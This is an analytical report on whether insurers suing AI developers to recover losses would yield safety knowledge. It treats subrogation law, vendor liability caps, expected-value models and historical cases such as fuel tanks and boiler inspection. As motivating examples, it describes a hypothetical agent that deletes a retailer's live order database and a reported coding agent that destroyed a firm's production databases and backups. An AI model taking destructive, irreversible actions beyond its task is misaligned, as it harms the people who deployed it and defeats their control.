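# Would insurers suing to recover AI losses produce real safety knowledge?

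## How insurers recover losses, and what counts as safety knowledge

Subrogation is an insurer's right, after paying a loss, to take over the policyholder's legal claim against whoever caused it. Polinsky and Shavell (2017), in *Subrogation and the Theory of Insurance When Suits Can Be Brought*, give the standard example. Driver B carelessly damages driver A's car. A's insurer pays for the repairs and then sues B in A's place, usually bearing most of the legal costs and keeping most of what it wins. The practice dates from antiquity and is common in US property, liability, health and disability policies. Polinsky and Shavell cite a study in which car insurers' income from subrogation equaled 27% of what they had paid out for collisions.

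Most recovery suits (lawsuits or claims in which an insurer uses this right to get its money back) are mundane. For example, a Wisconsin insurer is seeking $301,936 from Amazon, alleging that the thermostat in an Amazon Basics coffee maker failed and set a house on fire (Romero, 2026, *Insurer chases $302K from Amazon over coffee maker fire*). An insurer that has paid for an AI system's failure could use the same right against the company that built the system. Even if such a suit recovered the insurer's money, it might not teach anyone why AI systems fail or how to prevent those failures.

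### A retailer, its insurer and a developer

Suppose an online retailer gives an AI agent access to its order system. An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. This one runs on a model trained and supplied by another company, the developer. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the model in its own operations. The agent is told to clear out old test records but deletes the live order database. Repairs and lost sales cost the retailer $250,000. Its insurer pays $200,000, the policy limit, or the most it will pay for such an event.

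Something similar has happened. In April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS Software in nine seconds. The same article gives a reason to doubt that the retailer's insurer would pay. Cyber policies generally assume an intruder, but here the agent used valid credentials. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI losses outright. An insurer can recover only what it has paid, so what follows assumes that the insurer pays.

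The policy in the example is first-party insurance, which covers the policyholder's own losses. If the agent had instead sent customers' bank details to a stranger, the customers could have sued the retailer, and the retailer would have turned to its liability insurance, which covers what a policyholder owes to others. Blaming the software would not help the retailer much. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by the actuary James Li, explains that AI agents are not legal persons and that the law attributes their acts to their owners. In *When AI gets it wrong, the company holds the bag* (Urosevic, 2026), a broker at Gallagher likewise says that the company with the customer relationship has to answer for the failure, and that any claim against the technology supplier comes afterwards and separately. An insurer can take over that later claim. If the developer has its own liability insurance,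 the suit can become a dispute between two insurers.

An insurer that steps into the retailer's position gets no better claim than the retailer had, and two further rules limit that claim. First, an insurer may not use subrogation against its own policyholder, a rule that Claims Journal traces to an 1893 Supreme Court case. Second, courts in many states follow the "made whole" doctrine to varying degrees. The law firm Anderson Kill says this doctrine limits what an insurer may keep from a recovery while the policyholder still has uncompensated losses. Because the retailer is $50,000 short, a strict version of the rule would give it the first $50,000 that the developer pays, and the insurer would be paid only after that.

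### What the insurer has to prove

The most natural claim is breach of contract. In 2020 a hacker stole data from Blackbaud, a company that hosts donor records for non-profits. Several insurers paid for their policyholders' investigations and clean-up, then sued Blackbaud. In *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc*, Chief Justice Seitz (2026) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that such a claim under New York law requires a contract, performance by the customer, a breach by the supplier, and resulting damage. The breach must also have been a "substantial factor" in producing the damage. The court held only that the insurers had alleged enough to go on with the case, not that they had proved their claims.

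Insurers can also sue for negligence or products liability, neither of which depends on a broken promise. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes negligence as a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable physical injury, and products liability as strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for injuries caused by a product's defective design, manufacture or accompanying information. Both are a better fit when a delivery robot runs someone over than when a database is deleted. The insurers in the Blackbaud case also claimed negligence, but they lost that claim in the lower court and did not appeal it.

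So the contract matters a great deal, and the developer usually drafts it. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company supplies its models "as is", and the customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose. The terms exclude indirect and consequential damages, including lost revenue and lost data. They cap other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. If the retailer spends $3,000 a month on the model, the cap is $36,000 against a $200,000 payout, and under a strict made-whole rule the retailer could claim all $36,000. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar cap but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It also warrants that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. An insurer suing under that agreement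 would have good reason to look for gaps between the documentation and the model's behaviour, and for signs that the developer knew of a danger and ignored it.

Both contracts send disputes to binding arbitration, which takes them out of the public courts. Anthropic's also bars either side from assigning its rights without consent. Whether that clause would stop an insurer is uncertain, since subrogation can arise from a statute or a legal presumption as well as from an agreement. As a safeguard, the Blackbaud insurers also obtained assignments from their policyholders. Large customers can presumably negotiate better than these standard terms, though Mack finds in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* that AI vendors often allocate risk in their own favour. Carrier Management (2026) warns insurers to check vendor contracts for clauses that waive subrogation.

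The retailer may not have a contract with the developer. Weil and colleagues expect many firms to get their agents from intermediaries, who build on models from a handful of developers. An insurer faced a similar supply chain in *Axis Insurance Company v. Barracuda Networks, Inc* (Gelpí, 2025), a federal appeals court case. Zoll, a medical-device company, bought email services from Fusion, which relied on technology from Barracuda. A breach at Barracuda exposed the health information of Zoll's customers, and Zoll paid to settle their lawsuit. Axis, Fusion's insurer, took over Zoll's and Fusion's claims against Barracuda and lost on both. Zoll had no legal relationship with Barracuda that would support a claim for reimbursement; the judges called Barracuda "an independent contractor's independent contractor". Fusion had a contract with Barracuda, but it had left a limit on liability required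 by that contract out of its own customer agreement. The judges did not need to decide how the intruder got in to rule on either claim.

Even a successful claim can leave the cause of the AI's failure unexplained. A civil court decides whether one party's breach more likely than not caused a particular loss. The insurer could win by showing that the developer's documentation promised a confirmation step before any deletion and that the agent skipped it, without anyone having to find out why.

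### Three ways an insurer can learn about risk

Investigating a loss to recover money is only one way insurers learn, and probably not the main one. Insurers do it after something has gone wrong, examine a single event or a group of related ones, and look for someone else who is to blame and can pay. These investigations often start late. Carrier Management (2025) describes subrogation as a long-standing afterthought, with recovery teams starting work after the claim is paid, sometimes months later. Delay is a particular problem with AI agents. Li notes that they leave a thin audit trail and behave nondeterministically, so the same instruction may produce different actions.

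The search for somebody else to blame also filters what the insurer finds. The investigator might discover, for example, that the retailer's staff gave the agent a password with far wider powers than the job needed. That could be the most useful lesson from the incident, because other retailers are probably making the same mistake. But it would weaken the insurer's recovery claim, because the insurer cannot sue its own policyholder and the developer would use the finding as a defence.

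Underwriting means deciding, before any loss, whom to insure, on what conditions and at what price. Insurers base these decisions on application forms, inspections and their records of past claims. Underwriting can be useful even if the insurer doesn't understand what causes losses. If retailers whose agents may delete records without human approval file twice as many claims as the rest, the insurer can charge them more, or insist on approval, without learning what goes on inside the model. Weil and colleagues mostly have underwriting in mind when they propose premiums tied to safety standards and certification. But Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, notes in Tufts Now that insurers lack reliable records of AI incidents, and that past incidents will often be a weak guide to future ones because the technology changes so fast.

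Insurers can also pool money for research, for instance by paying a laboratory to test products. Unlike a suit to recover losses, joint research doesn't require an accident or a defendant. Sharing the cost also addresses the problem that when one insurer funds research alone, its competitors can benefit from the findings without paying for them.

These activities overlap in practice. An underwriter may read an engineer's report written for a recovery suit and change the questions on next year's application form, in which case recovery deserves the credit. But recovery deserves no credit for a standard that an insurer-funded laboratory publishes after testing a hundred cables, even if the same insurers are suing cable makers at the time. People who argue that insurance makes technology safer tend not to separate recovery from insurers' other safety work.

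### The claim, and four questions to put to it

CSIS's think-tank paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls insurance "one of the most effective safety regulators the United States has" and traces that record back to steam power. This report examines the narrower claim that insurers would produce safety knowledge by suing to recover what they pay for AI failures. Safety knowledge here means reliable findings on why a failure happens, how often it happens or what prevents it, held by people who can act on them.

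Insurers' lawsuits could produce safety knowledge for three reasons. First, insurers have money at stake and are willing to sue where their policyholders are not. Polinsky and Shavell show that risk-averse policyholders will pass up some suits that would pay off on average, and that insurers will bring them. Second, insurers see many losses. The Blackbaud insurers covered 97 of the company's clients and paid out a little over $2.1 million, or about $22,000 per client. Few charities would sue over that sum alone, and no single client could see the pattern across the other 96. Third, insurers can compel evidence through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. An insurer could demand a developer's test results and internal warnings, which an outside researcher can only request. Law360's *Del. Blackbaud Ruling Signals a New Era for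 Cyberinsurance* calls discovery "the battlefield" of cyber litigation, but says cyber insurers have historically made little use of subrogation.

A related argument, made in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), is that liability gives companies a financial reason to look for risks and test for them before release. Recovery suits may well have the same effect. But a developer that becomes more careful because it fears having to pay can keep everything it learns to itself, so deterrence doesn't prove that knowledge has spread.

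A finding of fault doesn't settle much either. If the Wisconsin insurer proves that the thermostat failed, that will establish which part of one coffee maker caused one fire, but not how many other thermostats are likely to fail or whether a different part would have prevented the fire. Four questions separate these kinds of knowledge, and they apply to a boiler explosion or a data breach as well as to the retailer's agent.

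1. Did the work identify a cause? "The agent deleted the database" only describes the event. The cause might be an over-powerful password, an ambiguous instruction, a bug in an intermediary's software or a tendency of the model itself, and each of these calls for a different repair, often by a different company.

2. Did it estimate a frequency? Insurers' claim files record the failures and leave out the uneventful days. Forty claims for deleted data mean one thing if 400 retailers run such agents and another if 400,000 do.

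3. Did it show that a remedy works? A sensible recommendation in an expert's report is not yet evidence. Somebody could run the same task a thousand times with the wide password and a thousand times with a narrow one, and count the deletions.

4. Did it reach people who could act on it? The developer can retrain the model, other retailers can restrict their agents, and a rival developer can check its own model for the same fault. A confidential settlement may inform only the developer, who perhaps knew already.

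## When a recovering insurer would pay to find the cause: theory and statistical tests

Finding out why an AI agent deleted a retailer's order database costs money, and an insurer will normally spend that money only if it expects to get it back. Economists have a simple model of when an insurer should sue. Adding one term to the model gives a rough idea of when an insurer should investigate and where it would stop.

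### When a suit pays

Polinsky and Shavell model a suit that costs k to bring and succeeds with probability q, in which case the court awards the harm, h. They prove that under the best possible insurance contract, the insurer sues if and only if qh > k, meaning that the suit makes money on average.

In the retailer's case the insurer has paid $200,000, so h = $200,000. Suppose that suing the developer would cost $50,000 and that the insurer, on the evidence it already has, would have a 30% chance of winning. These figures and the ones that follow are illustrative. The expected award is $60,000, so the expected profit is $10,000. The retailer might well decline to bring the same suit, because it would have a 70% chance of losing $50,000. An insurer with thousands of policies can bring every suit that is profitable on average, and in Polinsky and Shavell's model it passes the profit on in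 lower premiums. If one retailer in a hundred has such a loss each year, the premium falls by $100.

The rule is looser when a policy covers only part of the loss, as the retailer's does. The policyholder should then get a share of what the insurer wins, and the insurer should bring some suits that lose a little money on average, because the policyholder's share works as extra cover. But Polinsky and Shavell don't expect real contracts to contain instructions about when to sue, since the two sides have different information. In practice, the most a policyholder can hope for is probably an insurer that sues when qh > k.

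In one study, car insurers recovered 27% of their collision payouts. That rate is a poor guide to the recovery of AI losses, because most collisions are cheap to reconstruct and the law on them is familiar, so q is high and k is low.

Polinsky and Shavell were not writing about safety research, and their model leaves nothing to discover because all parties know q from the start. No case settles in the model either. When they do consider what a trial would reveal, they suggest that it would ordinarily miss hazards unrelated to the claim. Suppose that a homeowner's insurer sues a contractor over faulty wiring in the kitchen. If the homeowner had also left oily rags near the furnace in the basement, the insurer would ordinarily not learn of it from the suit, because the rags have no bearing on the claim. The retailer might have a second agent, with equally broad permissions, that issues refunds,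 and a suit about the deleted database could run for years without anyone mentioning that agent.

### Adding the cost of an investigation

Let f be the cost of forensic work, which includes preserving logs, reconstructing the agent's instructions, and perhaps rerunning the task. Suppose f is $40,000 and the work raises the insurer's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6, because the insurer can show that the agent skipped a confirmation step promised in the developer's documentation. The developer's standard contract caps damages at $36,000 for this retailer, and the table compares the insurer's options with and without that cap.

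| Option | Chance of winning | Most the insurer can win | Costs | Expected net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, sue on existing evidence | 0.3 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| No cap, investigate and sue | 0.6 | $200,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Cap, sue on existing evidence | 0.3 | $36,000 | $50,000 | −$39,200 |
| Cap, investigate and sue | 0.6 | $36,000 | $90,000 | −$68,400 |

Without the cap, the investigation triples the expected profit, because the extra 30 percentage points are worth $60,000 and cost $40,000. An insurer that would sue anyway should investigate whenever the rise in q, multiplied by h, exceeds f. An investigation can also make a suit worth bringing when it otherwise would not be. On these figures, the insurer needs a recoverable loss of about $167,000 to sue on the existing evidence, but only $150,000 if it investigates first. If the recoverable loss is below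 $150,000, the insurer neither investigates nor sues.

If a court would enforce the cap, an insurer certain to win would still recover only $36,000 from a suit that costs $50,000. For a smaller customer that pays the developer $2,000 a month, the cap would be $24,000, and suing would make even less financial sense. The prospect of recovery therefore gives the insurer no financial reason to sue or to find out what happened.

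In the table, the insurer commits to suing before it knows what the investigators will find. It can earn more by waiting for the findings. If the investigation has a 60% chance of producing conclusive evidence against the developer, and the insurer drops the matter otherwise, the insurer pays for a suit only when it will win. Its expected return then rises from $30,000 to $50,000.

In the other 40% of cases, the investigators might trace the deletion to a retailer's password that gave too much access. That ends the claim, but the insurer's underwriters can add a question about passwords to next year's application form. This is probably the best argument that the prospect of recovery produces knowledge, because it gives insurers a reason to pay for investigations whose results they cannot predict. However, outsiders are unlikely to hear about these results, because an unfiled claim leaves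 no court record.

### Why the investigation stops early

Once the insurer can show that the agent skipped the promised step, it has most of what it needs. To find out why, it would have to get access to the model, repeat the task under many different instructions and try possible fixes. Suppose this costs another $60,000 and raises the chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.65. That increase is worth $10,000 to the insurer, so it stops. The work might save other retailers millions of dollars, but the insurer would receive none of that money.

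A contract claim also does not require the insurer to estimate how often agents delete databases, to show that a password with more limited access or a retrained model would have prevented the deletion, or to tell other retailers anything.

Products liability is a partial exception. In many US states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable safer design was available, which gives an insurer a reason to pay for evidence about safer designs. But an expert can persuade a jury that one alternative was workable without measuring how well several alternatives perform. Products liability also applies mainly to physical injury and damage to property other than the product itself, so the rule would probably be of little use to the retailer.

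### Giving insurers the whole claim

If insurers investigate more when h is larger, one remedy is to let them sue for more than they have paid. *Deregulating Insurance Subrogation* (Rosenberg, 2002) proposed that first-party insurers own their policyholders' injury claims outright, including claims for pain and suffering and punitive damages, in return for lower premiums. Rosenberg expects insurers to pursue these claims more effectively than individuals do, because insurers are risk-neutral, can spread fixed costs over many cases and would have reason to invest in claims they owned entirely.

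If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's hip, the health insurer might pay $40,000 in medical bills, and a court might award another $160,000 for pain and suffering. Today the insurer's stake would be $40,000, and at the costs assumed above it would neither sue nor investigate. If it owned the whole claim, its stake would be $200,000 and it would do both. This is compatible with Polinsky and Shavell's result that, when an accident causes losses that money can't replace, the best contract lets the insurer keep the entire award, including the part for those losses. But the pedestrian can already hire a lawyer and sue, so the change would be partly in who investigates, and the gain in knowledge would be smaller than the jump from $40,000 to $200,000 suggests.

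Reinker and Rosenberg (2006), in *Improving Medical Malpractice Liability by Allowing Insurers to Take Charge*, applied the idea to medical malpractice. The malpractice system costs more than $20 billion a year, and they argue that litigation costs prevent or weaken most of the claims that deserve to succeed. Because patients' insurers would face doctors' insurers in case after case, they expect the two sides to cooperate, drop weak claims and perhaps set up a private system for resolving the rest.

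Such cooperation would make malpractice claims cheaper to resolve, but it could reduce what anyone learns from them, because two insurers that expect to meet in hundreds of cases have good reason to agree on a scale of payments and skip the expert reports. The retailer's insurer would gain little from owning the whole claim, because the retailer's losses are financial, the insurer has already paid most of them, and the developer's cap would apply no matter who owned the claim.

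### Whether insurers want less risk

Recovery is a small part of a larger dispute about whether insurers make the world safer. The traditional worry is moral hazard, in which insured people take less care because somebody else will pay. In a condensed version of *Outsourcing Regulation* published by the Cato Institute, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can more than offset this effect. Once a policyholder has paid the premium, every loss the policyholder avoids saves the insurer money. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and win customers.

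Ben-Shahar and Logue think that first-party insurers are poorly placed to regulate dangerous products, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from recovery suits. Health and life insurers rarely know which products their customers buy or how they use them, and often sell cover to whole groups without asking about individuals. Product liability insurers examine how a manufacturer designs, tests and inspects its goods. But the insurer that brings a recovery suit over an AI failure will often be a first-party insurer, and the developer's liability insurer, which can examine the design process, will be on the other side of the case. A successful suit might still improve safety by pushing costs onto the liability insurer, which could then demand better testing as a condition of cover. The suit would give that insurer some of its motive to investigate, but the knowledge would come from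 its underwriting.

Property insurers that write a policy for one business at a time may do better than health insurers here. The retailer's insurer can ask which model the agent uses and which systems the agent can access, but it still has to rely on what the developer says about how the model behaves.

Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, dispute that insurance improves loss prevention. They side with the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose evidence, they say, shows that it has a "net-negative" effect. They also distinguish reducing losses from shifting them. An insurer saves as much by denying a $200,000 claim as by preventing a $200,000 loss, and denial is often easier. Recovering $200,000 from the developer likewise shifts the loss to another company without restoring the deleted database. Any reduction in future losses depends on what the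 developer does next.

Avraham and Porat also explain why an insurer may not want to share safety advice. If it takes on enough responsibility for a customer's safety, a court may hold it liable for a later accident. Insurers of company directors have a further reason for caution, because a director who has heard about a danger may be easier to sue for ignoring it. An insurer that writes to the retailer about risky passwords might therefore create evidence against its own customer.

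Their third explanation is that safety work has spillovers. Rival insurers can copy a successful precaution without paying for it, and customers may become safe enough to stop buying insurance. Suppose that research costing $300,000 would prevent $2 million in losses a year across all insured retailers. An insurer with 5% of the market saves $100,000 a year, and it keeps that saving only until competition forces its premiums down. It will probably not pay for the research, although all the insurers together would recover the cost in about two months.

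Ben-Shahar and Logue offer part of an answer, which is that insurers can capture benefits that individual customers ignore. A hidden tracking device in one car discourages thieves from stealing others nearby, so drivers left to themselves buy too few. Insurers offer discounts, often of 20%, to drivers who install one. But an insurer captures only the benefit to its own customers. Rivals benefit too, and an insurer with a small market share still has only a small incentive.

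Recovery suits partly avoid the spillover problem, because the award goes to the insurer that sued. But the award rewards only investigation that helps win the suit. Any further investigation has the same spillovers as ordinary research, and secrecy is one of the few ways an insurer can protect its advantage. If it keeps its findings secret, it can price policies better than its rivals, but the retailers and developers who could fix the problem won't learn what it found.

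*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) finds the same problem among AI developers and argues that they spend too little on safety research partly because competitors share the benefits. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, suggests a specialized monopoly insurer, preferably owned by its policyholders, to cover a few major developers against catastrophes, but doubts that one would emerge without government intervention. The article also finds that insurers can improve safety much less where risks are small or where customers already punish a company for a bad product. The retailer's case looks like the second kind, since retailers can switch to another model if agents keep deleting their data.

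*The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers as a group benefit if the world stays somewhat risky, because people don't insure against dangers that have disappeared. Avraham and Porat's examples include autonomous cars, which they say could cut fatal accidents by 90% and shrink the industry's largest line of business by an estimated 60% by 2050. They report that commentators have seen insurers trying to slow the technology. But they decline to judge whether insurers increase risk on purpose, and their argument excludes extreme losses that hit many customers at once and could bankrupt an insurer.

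Insurers' shared interest in risk also has little effect unless they coordinate. An insurer deciding whether to spend $40,000 on forensic work will think about this year's claims, not the size of the insurance market in 2050. Indifference seems a more likely obstacle than hostility, because an insurer can do well without knowing why the agent failed. It can exclude AI losses, raise premiums or sue on a narrow breach of contract.

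### What strict liability would change

The calculation so far assumes that money spent on forensic work can raise the chance of winning. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many tort scholars doubt this because they think AI decision-making is so opaque that claimants usually won't be able to prove negligence or a defect. If they are right, q stays low however much the insurer spends. Under the mainstream theory, commercial suppliers of AI should therefore be strictly liable, so that claimants would not have to prove fault.

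Geistfeld, the reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, objects that this theory leaves out the cost of insurance. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot probably already has health insurance. If the developer is strictly liable, it buys liability insurance that covers the same medical bills and recovers the cost in its prices, so the public pays for the same coverage twice. Strict liability may still reduce accidents, but Geistfeld argues that the people it is meant to protect will be worse off if the safety benefit is smaller than the extra cost of insurance. Recovery suits could remove some of the duplication, since a health insurer that gets its money back can charge lower premiums, though each transfer between insurers also costs money.

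Geistfeld is concerned with personal injuries, but the retailer's case shows how a rule that makes recovery easier also removes much of the reason to look for a cause. Suppose strict liability raised the insurer's chance of winning to 0.9 on the existing evidence. Its expected profit from suing would be $130,000. A $40,000 investigation that raised the chance to 0.95 would add only $10,000 to its expected recovery, so the insurer would sue without it. The insurer would still need some forensic work to show that the developer's model, rather than the retailer's own software, caused the loss.

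Strict liability would instead give the developer a reason to find the cause of a loss, and the developer can inspect and retrain its own model. Developers may well be better investigators than insurers, though they could still keep the results private.

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, is more favorable to liability without fault, arguing that under certain conditions it gives stronger incentives than negligence for innovations that improve safety. Logue sketches a federal scheme modeled on workers' compensation, in which officials would decide claims and pay set benefits, and victims would lose the right to sue under state law for the harms covered. For AI that gives financial or legal advice, Logue would rely mainly on existing law. For the harms it covered, the federal scheme would eliminate the discovery battles of ordinary lawsuits, which are a source of evidence about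 causes. But it might count failures much better, since one body would receive claims that courts and insurers now handle separately. Ben-Shahar and Logue note that industry organizations already collect and analyze data for workers' compensation insurers.

### No-fault car insurance

Economists have paid little attention to subrogation. Polinsky and Shavell knew of only three publications that treat it formally, and found that none of the 37 articles in a standard handbook of insurance discusses it. Nobody appears to have tested whether recovery suits produce safety knowledge. The nearest statistical evidence comes from places where changes in the law affected who could sue, how insurers set prices, or whether insurers had to compete.

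Under no-fault car insurance, a driver's own insurer pays for injuries no matter who caused the crash, and the law restricts suits over relatively minor injuries. If the threat of a lawsuit makes people drive more carefully, restricting suits should lead to more deaths. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, examined all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They used instrumental variables, which are meant to separate the effect of a law from the circumstances that led a state to adopt it, and found that no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, in *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, also found higher rates of fatal accidents under no-fault in data from all states for 1982 to 1994. Some earlier studies had found no discernible effect,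 according to Knowledge at Wharton.

These results support the idea that liability deters carelessness, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it produces safety knowledge. Drivers already know that speeding and drinking cause crashes, so a driver who slows down for fear of a lawsuit has not discovered anything. A test of knowledge would have to measure something else, such as whether insurers identify dangerous junctions or faulty brakes sooner in states that allow more suits.

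RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* found that premiums and claim costs had grown in no-fault states relative to other states, mainly because of medical costs. Patterns of litigation and excessive claims had also become more alike in the two groups of states, which makes it harder to treat no-fault as a clean experiment in removing lawsuits. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that Anderson, who co-wrote the study, wanted further research into why medical costs had grown so dramatically.

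That open question is the most relevant part of the RAND study here because it suggests that having claim files and a motive to study them does not guarantee an explanation. Insurers in no-fault states had been paying these medical bills for years, so they had a direct financial interest in understanding them and must have held a vast number of records. Yet the reason for the increase remained unsettled, and the researchers trying to explain it belonged to an independent institute.

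### Risk-based prices for fuel tanks

The strongest evidence that private insurers can reduce accidents comes from underground fuel tanks, most of them at gas stations. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses a difference in policy between neighboring states. From the late 1980s, federal rules required tank owners to show that they could pay for cleaning up leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that covered the costs for a small fee, which was the same for new and rusting tanks. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund going, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

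Private insurers based their premiums on risk. One insurer's basic annual premium ran from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved over $5,300 in premiums, in present value, and cost at most about $3,000 more to buy. Yin and colleagues then compared annual leaks per 100 facilities, counting both active and closed sites.

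| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (public fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (public fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal standards were getting stricter. They fell by about 1.5 more per 100 facilities in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference of roughly 3,000 leaks over eight years. At $125,000 per cleanup, that saved about $400 million. Roughly half of this extra drop came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the rest came from sites that eventually closed. Michigan closed no more stations than its neighbors, but it closed more of the leaky ones.

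The comparison covers only three states, and Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it may have had more to gain from the federal standards. Installation dates are missing for 14% of tanks in Michigan, 53% in Illinois and 64% in Indiana, although this affects the figures for active facilities more than the overall count of leaks. Yin and colleagues call for the study to be repeated in the nine states that later closed their own funds. The result is still persuasive, because Michigan's advantage also appears among stations that operated continuously. Those in Michigan reduced their number of tanks, while those in Illinois and Indiana hardly did.

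Recovery played no part in this success and, as far as the study shows, neither did new research by insurers. Engineers already knew that steel tanks corrode and that fiberglass coatings and double walls help, and anti-corrosion equipment was on sale before Michigan changed its policy. The insurers contributed by turning this knowledge into prices that owners could act on, and their premium table gave each owner a rough estimate of the relative danger of different kinds of tank. But the table relied on features, such as age and wall thickness, that an insurer can check cheaply and that predict leaks for decades. An insurer pricing AI agents would have to work out which features matter, and might have to start again when the developer replaces the model.

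Yin and colleagues explain that Congress did not want to rely on liability alone to deal with leaking tanks. Lawsuits over leaks depended on opposing experts in geology, epidemiology and engineering, and courts were often poorly equipped to judge their evidence. Litigation was also slow, and a leak gets worse until someone stops it. Both problems seem likely to recur with AI.

### Monopoly and competition in Swiss building insurance

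If spillovers discourage safety work, a monopoly insurer should do more of it, because no rivals would share the benefit. Switzerland offers a rough test. *The Limits of Competition* (1996) compares 19 cantons in which a public monopoly insured buildings with seven in which private insurers competed. For very similar cover, the monopolies charged 70% less. They spent substantially more on preventing fires, and their damage rates were much lower. *On the Efficiency of a Public Insurance Monopoly* (Kirchgässner, 2007) also examines the Swiss case.

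The low prices prove little about safety. *The Limits of Competition* attributes much of the gap to the private companies' higher spending on sales and administration. Jametti and von Ungern-Sternberg (2003) later argued that the usual measure for comparing insurers, claims divided by premiums, can be badly misleading. They found public insurers about 20% more cost-efficient, using data on 19 insurers and a method designed to correct for this problem. That is much less than 70%, though the two figures measure different things.

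The prevention spending is more interesting because the spillover argument predicts it. But the evidence is only a comparison between cantons that may differ in other ways, such as building materials or fire services, and the monopolies were also public bodies. The example also gives little support to the idea that recovery suits produce knowledge. A monopoly benefits from fire prevention because it pays for nearly every building that burns, whether or not there is anyone to sue. And much of the money may have gone on hydrants and fire engines, which save buildings without adding to knowledge of how fires start.

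## The history of insurer-funded laboratories, codes and inspection

American insurers have paid for research into accidents for more than a century. They helped fund boiler inspection, the National Electrical Code and modern crash tests, and people who expect insurers to make AI safer often cite this record. But the money came from premiums, not recovery suits, and the suits did not prompt the work either. For electrical and fire-safety products, manufacturers gradually took over the cost.

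### Steam boilers

In the 1850s boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to Munich Re, the reinsurer that now owns the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. *Fales & Gray Explosion Underscores Need for a Hartford Hospital* describes one such explosion, which killed 16 workers at a railroad-car factory in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1854. Factory owners tended to regard the explosions as acts of God. In 1857 several young Hartford businessmen formed a club to discuss science, and they often talked about boilers. Some of them later founded Hartford Steam Boiler, which opened in 1866, a year after an explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,800 people.

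The idea of combining boiler insurance with inspection came from England. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, explains that a Manchester association began inspecting boilers in 1855 but did not pay for explosions. In 1859 another English company added insurance to the inspections, and Hartford Steam Boiler sold the same combination. In Hartford's early years, a factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40 a year. By the time Fitch wrote, for the fiftieth anniversary of the American business, about half of all premiums went on inspection.

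The inspectors kept count of what they found. These are some of the entries for 1915.

| Defect | Cases found | Judged dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Scale stuck to the boiler | 42,673 | 1,557 |
| Defective tubes or flues | 15,156 | 6,683 |
| Overloaded safety valve | 1,489 | 453 |
| No pressure gauge | 40 | 40 |

Over the ten years to 1915, the company's inspectors found 1,685,920 defects and judged 184,240 of them dangerous. Such records help show where to look. Scale was the most common problem but seldom urgent, while nearly half of the faulty tubes were dangerous. Unlike claim files, which record only failures, inspection records cover boilers that are working normally, so the company could learn how common a fault was before it caused a loss.

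Fitch reports that inspection lowered insurers' losses and that skimping on it was likely to raise them. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. "Dangerous" was the inspector's opinion, and nobody knows how many of those 184,240 defects would have led to an explosion. In April 1869, Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* carried the company's report that only one of the 2,500 boilers in its care had been damaged that month, and only slightly. But factory owners who paid for inspections were probably more careful than the rest, so it isn't fair to compare their boilers with others. Disasters also continued despite inspection, including an explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, that killed 58 people in 1905.

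Locomotive boilers provide a better clue, since most were uninsured and they exploded often. A few years before Fitch wrote, the federal government began requiring that it approve how they were designed, built and inspected, and he noticed that explosions decreased soon afterwards. If he was right about the cause, inspection worked without an insurer, and insurance mainly provided a way to pay for inspecting factory boilers.

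The damaged boiler of 1869 also shows why an insurer might investigate a loss when there is nobody to sue. An inspector went to Providence at once and examined the ruptured metal, and the company paid for the repair. The company had reason to find the cause because it insured 2,499 other boilers. It was also the only American boiler insurer for 17 years, so it had no rivals to copy its findings. Its rules eventually spread anyway. According to Munich Re's *If it were just insurance, it wouldn’t be HSB*, the "Hartford Standards" became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers.

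### City fires

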